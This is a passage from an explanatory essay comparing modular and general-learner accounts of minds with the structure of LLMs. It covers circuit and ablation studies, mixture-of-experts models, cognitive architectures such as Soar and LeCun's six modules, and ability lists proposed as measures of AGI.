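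where *m* is the whole model's score, *m*₀ is its score on the other prompt, and *m*꜀ is the score with only the circuit left alone. If the whole model favours the right answer by 8 points, the other prompt makes it favour the wrong one by 8, and the circuit alone favours the right answer by 6, then *F* is 14/16, or about 88%. They kept the smallest circuit that reached 85%.

Five of their tasks tested grammar, word forms and word meanings. The others tested abilities that people exercise through language, such as tracking which object is in which box. If a model had one language system, the circuits for the language tasks should have overlapped heavily. The typical overlap between them was 15%, compared with 11% between a language task and one of the other tasks, so the two groups were barely separate. Closely related tasks can overlap more, as the title of *Different types of syntactic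 agreement recruit the same units* (2025) indicates.

A different measure showed a clearer division. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and found that a circuit for one language task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another. Between language tasks and the rest, circuits typically recovered 1% in one direction and 5% in the other. These numbers are all small, but when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the language tasks formed a separate group.

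Much of the apparent conflict with Han and colleagues may come from how much of the network each team included. When Han and colleagues widened their lists to the top 5% of neurons, their figures were 14.1% and 10.2%, close to the 15% and 11% that Hanna and colleagues found for connections. Both sets of results fit a model that has a small specialised core for each domain and a large remainder that the domains share.

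Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used the same method to separate an ability from the words that express it. Their models used similar circuits to work out "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but different circuits when they only had to spell the sum out in words. The circuit evidently depends on the task as well as on the input's form.

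They also compared two tasks that should both involve working out how parts fit into a whole. In one, a model had to find the part of a sum to calculate first. In the other, it had to find the head word of the smallest phrase in a sentence. Neither task's circuit could perform the other task. This counts against a single mechanism for nested structure, though a model may do arithmetic without working out the structure of the sum. Kisako and colleagues warn that even a low overlap does not show that two mechanisms are independent, because a few shared connections may matter more than hundreds of others.

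### Logic in two dimensions

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, found a much sharper separation in two models of about the same size as those. At each layer, a model's state at each position in the text is a list of roughly 4,000 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. The researchers looked for the fewest directions in this space that a model needs to judge whether a simple argument is valid. One argument said that a desk is pink, and that it is pink if it is cool, so it must be cool. This is invalid because a desk that isn't cool could also be pink.

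Two directions in a middle layer of Qwen3-8B were enough for the model to judge the arguments, and in Gemma-4-12B one was enough. Removing only those directions lowered accuracy on the arguments from 99% to 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Scores for factual knowledge, remembering words and multiplication did not change. When only those directions were kept, the models still judged 99% of arguments correctly, but their scores on the other tasks fell to chance or below. The same held for arguments made of nonsense words.

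Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret this as a core machinery for logic. But one direction can hold little more than a verdict, such as "valid" or "invalid", and the models' states at around these layers already showed almost perfectly whether an argument was valid. Earlier layers needed more directions. The researchers may therefore have found where the models store the result of reasoning done elsewhere by less specialised parts. Removing that result would disrupt the models' answers even if it left the reasoning itself intact.

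A model can also have specialised parts and a common channel between them. Kean and Boix-Adsera describe work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who found a small set of representations in language models that resembles Baars's global workspace. The models need these representations to report what they are processing and to reason flexibly, but not to parse text or make routine inferences.

### Fractured and entangled representations

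Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, even in networks that perform well. In a fractured representation, the network stores one concept as several disconnected pieces and uses each in different situations. If a network has one procedure for adding numbers in calculus and another for adding them in physics, improving one does not improve the other. In an entangled representation, things that should be independent affect each other, so changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves behind her. Kumar and colleagues compare the result to badly written software, full of copied code and special cases.

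Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network receives the position of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the picture. The same procedure turns each unit's activity into a picture, which shows how the network builds up its result. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project in which people repeatedly chose pictures they found interesting and bred variations of them, with no final picture in mind. Kumar and colleagues then trained another network in the usual way to draw the same skull. Unlike the trained network, whose units were a jumble, the bred network had units for sensible features of the picture, and varying its weights varied those features.

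A network trained on one picture differs greatly from one trained on a large part of everything people have written. Still, Hanna and colleagues found low overlap between language tasks, and Csordás and colleagues observed repeated learning, both of which are roughly what fracture would produce. Evidence from arithmetic is mixed. Kisako and colleagues found similar circuits for sums in numerals and in words, so this skill is not split by notation. But they also cite research suggesting that LLMs do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one general procedure.

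The ablation results are more reassuring about entanglement. If abilities in different domains were badly tangled, disabling the neurons for one should have lowered performance in the others by more than 2.5 points. LLMs may therefore be reasonably well divided between broad domains but still fractured within each one. Researchers could test for fracture by improving one skill in a single setting, such as teaching a model a quicker way to add fractions in recipes, and checking whether the improvement appears in carpentry and chemistry.

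### Why specialised parts might form

One possible reason is interference. Han and colleagues point out that predicting the next word of a detective story may require logic to eliminate suspects, social reasoning to find a motive, and physical reasoning to work out the path of a bullet. If the same neurons had to represent all of these at once, the signals could get mixed up. Learning creates a similar problem. When a network takes a small training step to reduce its error on task A, its error on task B changes by roughly

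Δ*L*_B ≈ −η (∇*L*_A · ∇*L*_B)

Here η is the step size, and each gradient ∇*L* lists how much that task's error would rise per unit increase in each weight. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the tasks share one weight, and that increasing it by one unit would reduce A's error by 2 and raise B's by 3. With η at 0.1, a training step on A raises the weight by 0.2 and B's error by 0.6. If the tasks depend on different weights, every product is zero, so training on A doesn't change B's error. If raising the shared weight reduces both errors, training on either task also improves the other.

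Interference should therefore push conflicting tasks into separate neurons but let compatible tasks share them, which could explain why arithmetic and code use many of the same neurons. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results weaken a rival one, that brains specialise to save energy by keeping most neurons quiet. Language models specialised even though training does not penalise them for active neurons. Saving energy may still have contributed to specialisation in brains.

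Changing goals may also cause modularity. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect whether exactly one of the first two inputs was on *and* exactly one of the last two was on. Circuits that evolved towards this goal alone usually worked, but their wiring was tangled. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this one and a version with "or" in place of "and". Those circuits developed a separate part for each pair of inputs and a third part that combined the results, and they adapted to each switch within a few generations. This depended on the goals sharing sub-problems, which let a circuit keep its parts and change only how it combined them.

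Penalising connections may also make networks more modular. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an artificial retina. The goal never changed, but selection also penalised some networks for their connections. These became much more modular than the others and adapted faster to new problems. This pressure is probably strong in brains, where long fibres take up space and use energy. It is largely missing from transformers, whose designers fix the wiring beforehand, although training often includes a small penalty on large weights.

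The changing-goals explanation of modularity fits language models better. Each sentence is a slightly different problem, and the problems combine the same skills in new ways, much as in Kashtan and Alon's simulation. The explanation could also account for the disorder that Kumar and colleagues found, since they trained each network to produce one fixed picture. If so, varied training should reduce fracture, and larger networks trained on one narrow task should still show it.

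### Whether the domains come from people

Han and colleagues compare their result to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds. When unrelated animals evolve the same solution to a problem, biologists take it as a sign that the solution suits the problem. If brains and language models separately develop the same four parts, that organisation may suit any system that has to solve such varied problems.

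But language models are connected to brains, because they learn from what people write. People with separate systems for physical and social reasoning may write about those subjects in different ways, and a model could pick up the division from the text. This objection applies less to the network that separated faces from objects, which learned from photographs, though people had chosen and labelled them. Still, language models show that a learner can acquire specialised parts without anything like a gene for each one. This supports Karmiloff-Smith's view that such parts can form during learning, but it doesn't show that children's brains specialise in the same way.

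Researchers could separate the two explanations by training several copies of a model from scratch and adding texts about two invented subjects to the training data. For some copies, the same clues would support opposite conclusions in the two subjects. For the others, both subjects would follow the same rules, but the texts about each would have different vocabulary and imaginary authors. If the neurons separated only when the rules conflicted, interference would be the likely cause, and brains that face the same conflicts might well divide in the same way. If they separated just as much when the rules agreed, the model would be sorting its knowledge by how people write, and its resemblance to the brain would be much weaker evidence about how minds have to be built.

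## Designs for general AI: built parts, one learner, or learned parts

Some researchers treat the step from a theory of the mind to a design for a machine as obvious. Wu (2025), in *Model of human cognition*, proposes four modules, for vision, meaning, prediction and control, on the grounds that anyone who wants a machine to generalise as people do must first understand human cognition. The reasoning behind such proposals usually runs like this:

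1. The human mind has a certain organisation, such as separate modules.
2. People can do so many things because of that organisation.
3. A machine that has to do the same things needs the same organisation.
4. So engineers should build it in.

People might have that organisation for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and grows from a genome too small to list its connections. Evolution can change the brain only a little at a time. Engineers can buy more electricity, copy a trained network in minutes, or scrap a design and start again.

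A shared task can still favour a shared solution, as Han and colleagues suggested when they compared brains and LLMs to birds and bats. Aeroplanes and birds both have wings because both need lift. But a bird's wings also push it forward, while aeroplanes became practical only with a separate part for propulsion, which the English engineer George Cayley proposed in 1799. Aeroplanes were therefore more modular than birds. So even when the problem is the same, an animal's organisation is a weak guide to how finely designers should divide a machine.

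The final step is also doubtful. Even if a machine needs certain parts, training may produce them, so building them in could be a waste of effort.

Designers fix the architecture in advance. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) define an architecture as the modules, their connections, and the kinds of knowledge they can hold, but not the algorithms inside them. They compare it to a doctor's routine of noting symptoms, making a diagnosis, treating the patient and checking the result. The routine stays the same for years while the doctor's knowledge of diseases keeps changing.

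### Minsky's society of agents

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described a mind made of many simple agents, none of them intelligent. His best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on three others. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End checks whether it is high enough. Add relies on Find, Get and Put, and Get relies on agents that grasp and move. Builder only turns other agents on and off, so the ability to build belongs to the whole group.

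To settle conflicts without a central chooser, Minsky proposed that an agent loses influence over its competitors when the agents under it stay in conflict. If Builder is adding to a tower while Wrecker is trying to knock it down, the conflict weakens Play, which is in charge of both, and the child may go off to eat instead. This partly answers Fodor's worry about how a mind full of specialists decides what to do, since it explains how a deadlock ends. It doesn't explain how the child comes to do something sensible.

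Minsky thought that intelligence comes from diversity and that "the trick is that there is no trick". His theory is a suggestive account of how a mind might be organised, but he never turned the whole theory into a working program, so there is little evidence that a machine built this way would be generally intelligent.

### One cycle of the Common Model of Cognition

Other researchers did build complete architectures. The best known are Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed from the 1980s, and ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson designed to reproduce the results of experiments on people. In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom combined the features that these and similar systems shared into what researchers now call the Common Model of Cognition. De los Riscos and colleagues contrast it with an earlier attempt at merging several architectures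 that was meant to include everything.

The model has five parts: perception, action, working memory, a declarative memory for facts, and a procedural memory for if–then rules. Suppose a person is adding 37 and 15 and has reached the right-hand column:

1. Perception puts the digits 7 and 5 into working memory, which already holds the goal of adding the column.
2. Procedural memory compares all its rules with the contents of working memory at once, and selects one that matches: "if the goal is to add two digits, look up their sum".
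3. The rule puts a request for the sum into working memory, which ends the cycle.
4. Declarative memory finds the fact that best fits the request, "7 + 5 = 12", and returns it.
5. In a later cycle, another rule matches this result and tells the action system to write 2.

Each cycle in the model corresponds to about 50 milliseconds of human thought. Much happens in parallel, but only one rule can act per cycle, and all complex thought has to come from long sequences of cycles.

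The five parts are horizontal faculties in Fodor's sense, like those in Buckner's architecture, because none is devoted to a subject such as cheats or living things. In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the model on brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. It was better than six alternatives at predicting how activity in one large brain region affected activity in others. The alternatives were all simple hierarchies or hubs, so the result only modestly supports the model as a description of people.

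An architecture such as Soar gives engineers limited guidance, because it does nothing useful until somebody supplies the knowledge. In a US military exercise in 1997, Soar programs flew simulated warplanes using more than 5,000 rules. Soar can also learn new rules from its own problem-solving, but people wrote most of the knowledge those programs used.

### Yudkowsky's levels of organisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, argued for built parts in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which he wrote in 2002 and published in 2007. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence, and drew on Cosmides and Tooby to argue that a mind is a system of many interdependent parts. He arranged these in five levels:

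- code, or neurons in a brain
- sensory modalities, such as vision, which also produce mental images
- concepts, which a mind abstracts from experience and can apply to those images
- thoughts, which combine concepts
- deliberation, in which a series of thoughts solves a problem.

Yudkowsky's example was "triangular light bulb". To understand the phrase, a person imagines a light bulb and then uses the concept *triangular* to change its shape. A program that stores only the words has no imagined bulb to change. He thought earlier AI had failed partly because it had symbols for concepts without the levels beneath them.

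He did not want engineers to copy people exactly. Evolution gave us senses suited to our ancestors' surroundings, and he suggested that an AI could also have a modality for computer code, to let it perceive a program's structure as directly as we see a shape.

Today's LLMs count against his expectation that designers would have to work out much of the detail at each level. They learned to use concepts and write long chains of reasoning mainly through general training procedures. They also developed something like an order of levels, though no designer assigned functions to particular layers. Han and colleagues found neurons important for language from the early layers onwards, while those important for reasoning were concentrated in the middle and later layers. This fits the idea that a mind has to interpret a problem before it can solve it.

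### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, combined built parts with learning in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022). His design has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts how that state will change if the machine acts in a certain way.
- The cost module scores how undesirable a state is. Designers fix one part of it, which plays the role of pain or hunger, and another part learns to predict future costs.
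- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The actor proposes actions.
- The configurator prepares the other five for the task at hand.

To plan, the machine looks for the actions *a*₁, …, *a*_T that give the lowest total cost:

minimise Σₜ *C*(*s*ₜ), where *s*ₜ₊₁ = Pred(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, Pred is the world model and *C* is the cost. Suppose a robot can move its hand left, move it right or keep it still, and it looks three moves ahead. The world model predicts the results of all 27 sequences, and the cost module scores them. The robot makes the first move of the sequence with the lowest cost, then plans again. With many possible actions, it would follow the gradient of the cost instead of trying every sequence.

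LeCun thinks the world model should not predict every detail, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, instead summarises the present scene and a later one as lists of numbers, and learns to predict the second summary from the first. The network could make its error zero by giving every scene the same summary, so training has to keep the summaries varied and informative.

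The fixed cost functions in LeCun's design resemble Byrnes's steering subsystem. LeCun suggested that people have a single world model, which the configurator sets up for each task, and that this is why they can consciously plan only one thing at a time. Cosmides and Tooby would instead expect many separate models for objects, animals and people. LeCun's machine is modular in that it has distinct faculties, but each faculty is close to a general learner.

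### Where LeCun's programme stands

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now pursues the idea at AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers LLMs a dead end. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

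A 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues illustrates his complaint about language models. They trained a transformer on directions for taxi journeys in New York, and it learned to give valid routes almost every time. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%. It had apparently learned which directions usually follow one another without acquiring a reliable map. The study shows that prediction can succeed without a good world model, but this model was small and trained only on directions, so larger models may still have one.

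LeCun and Randall Balestriero also reported in October 2026 that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) makes a similar comparison, measuring how closely a model's representations match those of DINOv2, a network trained on images. Language models scored between 0.09 and 0.16. The difference between a JEPA trained on text and Mistral-7B, a language model from 2023, was too small to be meaningful. The JEPA scored 0.037 higher than a network trained on the same texts to predict the next word.

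Because the texts were the same, the gap of 0.037 is good evidence that LeCun's training method can produce better representations from a given amount of data. It is weak evidence about his whole design, because a model can closely match an image network and still plan badly.

Some work does test planning. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method LeCun helped develop for adjusting a world model during planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected. But the configurator has to do much of what Fodor assigned to central systems, and LeCun's 2022 paper left open how it would learn to break a complicated task into parts. Until someone answers that question, good results from the world model cannot show that the six modules would together produce general intelligence.

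### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued against building in knowledge in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He thought researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of putting their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then slows, and a simpler method that can use much more computing power overtakes the program. Search and learning, in his view, are the two methods that benefit most from extra computing power.

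In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those that tried to reproduce a master's understanding. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned in 2017 by playing against itself, without human games, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Sutton described similar histories in speech recognition and vision. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to build in, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them.

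The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that successful learning systems also contain human ideas. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition at the time, work partly because their designers built them to detect a pattern wherever it appears in a picture. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and a method for searching through moves.

In a 2020 experiment at Google, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers to classify photographs. Transformers have much less built-in knowledge of pictures than convolutional networks do. They did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Built-in structure made up for a lack of data, but became a handicap once data was plentiful. Sutton's lesson should therefore apply best to subjects such as language and code, where examples are abundant, and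 least to those where each example is costly or dangerous to collect.

The success of LLMs is the strongest evidence for Sutton's view since he wrote his essay. The same broad approach, scaled up, has produced systems that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, without hand-written theories of how to do any of these things. But Sutton himself argued in 2025 that LLMs depend on imitating what people have written, and that a machine that learned from its own experience would eventually overtake them.

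### Start-up knowledge of objects and people

In their 2017 paper "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People", Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made the best-known case for starting AI systems with more knowledge. They argued that children learn quickly because they have "start-up software" for intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. A child who expects objects to be solid and people to have goals has far fewer possibilities to consider when something new happens.

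Their main example was *Frostbite*, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A network from DeepMind practised for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional tester who had practised for two hours. People can also take on a new goal straight away, such as getting the lowest possible score, but the network would have had to train again.

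For physics, Lake and colleagues favoured something like the physics engine in a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, the mind would run a rough simulation several times with slightly different starting positions and count how often the tower falls. The same engine could make other predictions, such as which way the blocks would fall. A network trained to judge towers on up to 200,000 examples could make only the kind of prediction it was trained to make. Lake and colleagues allowed that a machine might learn such an engine instead of having engineers write it by hand.

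Their complaint about how much practice AI systems need is now much weaker. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero exceeded the average human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It had no built-in physics and learned its own model of each game. But it did poorly on *Frostbite*, scoring about 300, compared with over 4,300 for the human tester.

In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, tested whether a JEPA could learn intuitive physics from ordinary videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, for example, an object might vanish behind a screen. They counted an answer as correct if the model's prediction error was larger for the impossible clip. The model got 98% right on one set of clips, where guessing would give 50%, but under 70% on two others. A version trained on only a week of unique footage still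 did better than chance.

That seriously challenges the claim that a learner *needs* core knowledge of objects, though it does not show that babies lack it. Machines have also learned to reason about people. The six LLMs that Han and colleagues studied had no built-in engine for reasoning about either objects or people, yet on average they answered more than 80% of social and physical problems correctly. Lake and colleagues were right that a capable machine needs to understand both, but the evidence since then mostly favours learning as the way to gain that understanding, at least where there is far more data than any child receives.

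### How a token reaches an expert

Many large language models now have separate parts by design, but their designers leave it to training to decide what the parts do. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks, called experts, where an ordinary transformer has one. A router gives each expert a score for the current token, keeps the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs:

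*y* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*), with *g*ᵢ = exp(*r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*r*ⱼ)

*x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, *r*ᵢ is the router's score for expert *i*, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is that expert's output, and both sums cover only the chosen experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router keeps the top two, those two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the others don't run. The next layer has its own router, which chooses again. Designers usually also push the router to spread tokens across the experts, because otherwise a few may get nearly all of them and the rest learn little.

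Routing each token to only a few experts is meant to save computing. Cohere's model Command A+ has 218 billion parameters but uses about 25 billion for each token, because its routers choose 8 of 128 experts. Despite the name, an expert need not specialize in a subject such as chemistry or French.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether Command A+ has such specialists. For each of six subjects (mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they disabled the 16 experts that the routers favoured most strongly. They counted a group as a module if disabling it harmed its own subject more than disabling 16 random experts did, and harmed every other subject at most a third as much as its own.

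Only the Arabic group of experts reliably looked like a module. Disabling it raised the model's uncertainty about the next token of Arabic text from the equivalent of about 8 equally likely choices to about 49. Disabling the mathematics experts lowered scores by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, but those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, respectively. The Spanish group looked like a module on one collection of texts but not on another.

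Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, so a router can recognise it easily, whereas mathematics and general reasoning probably share machinery. The apparent conflict with the clear division that Han and colleagues found in other models may reflect the very different sizes of the modules studied. Han and colleagues picked out the most important 0.1% of individual neurons, while 16 experts out of 128 is an eighth of the total. A model may have small specialised groups of neurons that do not match the parts its designers gave it.

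### Four experts modelled on the brain

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) decided beforehand what each expert should do. They took a small pretrained language model and made four copies of every layer, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Each copy corresponds to a brain network. Researchers find the first three networks with the localisers for language, difficult problems and theory of mind. The fourth is the default mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine things. A router sends each token to one of the four copies at each layer.

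The researchers trained the model in three stages. First, they trained the experts on 3,055 worked problems. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had labelled each sentence of the solutions with the expert it suited, and only that expert learned from it. Then they froze the experts and trained the router to choose among them. Finally, they trained everything together on 939,000 ordinary examples with no labels. The experts' specialties could have changed during this last stage, but they largely stayed the same.

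In an earlier version of the paper, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) compared the resulting model with the original model, which had no experts, and with a model whose four experts had randomly assigned initial training examples. All three models trained on the same examples. The scores are averages over six sets of problems.

| Starting model | No experts | Random experts | Brain-like experts | Brain-like, least relevant expert removed |
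|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 37.7 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8 | 33.6 | 36.3 | 37.4 |

The comparison with random experts is the most informative, because those models had the same number of parts and parameters as the brain-like ones. The brain-like division beat a random one by 1.1 points in OLMo and 2.7 in Llama, so how the model is divided matters. The evidence for dividing it at all is weaker, since the brain-like Llama did better than the undivided model on two sets of problems and slightly worse on the other four. The researchers also chose which expert to remove by judging which was least relevant to each test, so the results in the last column depend on knowing the kind of problem in advance.

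Removing individual experts confirmed that they had different functions. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. Removing the language expert reduced most scores to about the level of guessing. The localiser for theory of mind failed to pick out the social expert, perhaps because it used only ten pairs of stories. The 2026 version adds models with 3 billion parameters and compares models' behaviour with people's in seven psychological experiments. The brain-like models resembled people more closely than the others did. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) describes the brain-like models' reasoning scores as matching or beating those of the alternatives.

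These results show that a few thousand examples can give a model lasting, human-like divisions that engineers can switch off one at a time, but not that general AI needs such divisions. If Sutton is right, the advantage should shrink as models and training sets grow, because a large undivided model would learn a good division on its own. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison with random experts at 10 and 100 billion parameters.

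### A language model in a robot's body

Robots are a hard test for a general learner because written text doesn't explain how to keep one's balance. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when given suitable controls. This is evidence against the view that a model trained largely on text can contribute nothing to physical action, although today's models also learn from images.

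How much the finding favours a single learner depends on how directly the models controlled the robot's joints. They mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves. They succeeded when they used simple orientation tools or supervised a controller already trained to move the body, and they could not control a humanoid without such a controller. When they succeeded with a controller, the success came from two specialised parts working together.

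The division has a practical basis. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that language models think slowly and so leave long gaps between commands, which is too slow for a robot that has started to fall. Animals also need to act before slow reasoning has finished, which is why a mouse has a quick escape circuit in its brainstem. This shared constraint has led evolution and engineers to similar designs.

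The bitter lesson also applies inside the controller, a part that engineers chose to keep separate. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who had devised a set of difficult tasks for humanoids said he had expected some of them, such as inserting a key, to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did them using only cameras, after learning from more demonstrations.

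### Parts outside the network

Leading AI systems surround a language model with other programs. The model writes a command, such as a search or a calculation. Another program carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. A memory file lets the model keep notes that would otherwise disappear when the context fills up. In 2023 Theodore Sumers and colleagues described such agents in terms of cognitive architectures. The context serves as working memory, stored notes serve as declarative memory, and each cycle ends with choosing an action. Engineers have returned to something like the Common Model, with a trained network in place of thousands of hand-written rules.

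An agent that uses tools resembles Fodor's mind more than Cosmides and Tooby's. It has narrow, quick, encapsulated devices such as calculators at the edges, and a system that can think about any subject in the middle. Tool use is therefore evidence for specialised parts in jobs with exact methods, but not for building reasoning itself from such parts. An agent can also write a new tool when it needs one, whereas evolution could not give our ancestors a new module within a lifetime.

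*Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) goes further and argues that agents need separately built modules for different kinds of cognition, because an LLM has only one mechanism. Han and colleagues' results weaken that premise, since one training procedure can produce several specialised groups of neurons. The paper also argues that engineers can retrain or replace a separate module without rebuilding the whole system, which is a better argument and does not depend on psychology. Human brains did not evolve to be maintained by engineers, so engineers may have good reasons to separate parts that a brain combines.

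The agents in a team often run on the same network with different instructions, so they are copies of one general learner and not a collection of evolved specialists. A team saves time because the copies work in parallel and each has less to consider. An agent that checks one step of a long proof can ignore the rest, much as the detective saved time by consulting 20 beliefs instead of 100. Something still has to divide the work so that each agent gets what it needs, and in many teams another copy of the same model does this.

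## Lists of abilities as a target for general AI

Engineers who let training determine a machine's internal structure still have to decide what the machine should be able to do and how to tell whether it is general. They can list the abilities of the human mind and test the machine on each one. People who disagree about modules could in principle agree on such a list. But someone has to decide where one ability ends and the next begins, and the best-known lists take those boundaries from research on people.

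### Ten domains from intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped most major intelligence tests since the late 1990s. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. It grew out of more than a century of work in which psychologists gave people many different tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together.

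Each of the ten domains is worth ten points, so the total is a percentage.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a dropped glass bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Correct the errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
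| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
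| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points in each domain are divided among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so two graders could give the same machine somewhat different scores.

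These scores date from October 2025. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models, although AI had improved a lot by then. On an index of general performance from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The index isn't a percentage, so nobody can convert that rise into an AGI score, but 57% certainly no longer describes the best models.

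### Comparing a machine with a sample of people

Google DeepMind published a different list in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, name eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a response.

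They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which use several of the others at once. The eight basic faculties are all horizontal in Fodor's sense. Cosmides and Tooby would expect social cognition to have mechanisms of its own, but here it appears only as a combination of other faculties.

To score a machine, researchers would give the same tasks to the machine and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The machine's score for each of the ten faculties would be the percentage of those people it outperforms.

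This is a lower standard than 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which they describe as mastery of everything they test. Many ordinary adults would score below 100%, so a machine could match a typical person in every ability and still not count as AGI by their definition. Burnell and colleagues have plotted profiles for three imaginary systems but have not yet scored a real one. They report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

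### What a factor is

The statistical method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is factor analysis. In its simplest form, it treats a person's score on test *i* as

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ

Here *f* is a hidden quantity, called a factor, that differs from person to person. The loading λᵢ shows how strongly the test depends on the factor, and *e*ᵢ covers everything else that affects the score. If the scores and the factor are on a standard scale and the *e*s are unrelated to *f* and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a history test with a loading of 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.56. Researchers know only the correlations, and infer the factors that would best explain them.

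A factor is therefore a pattern in the differences between people, and it need not match any part of a person. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so a factor analysis of limb measurements would find a factor for size, even though no organ corresponds to it. Thomson's overlapping components can likewise produce a general factor without a general mechanism, and a mechanism that works equally well in everyone does not show up in the factors. Reading and writing make up one of the ten domains, but people learn both at school, and some of the differences between adults surely come from how much schooling they had.

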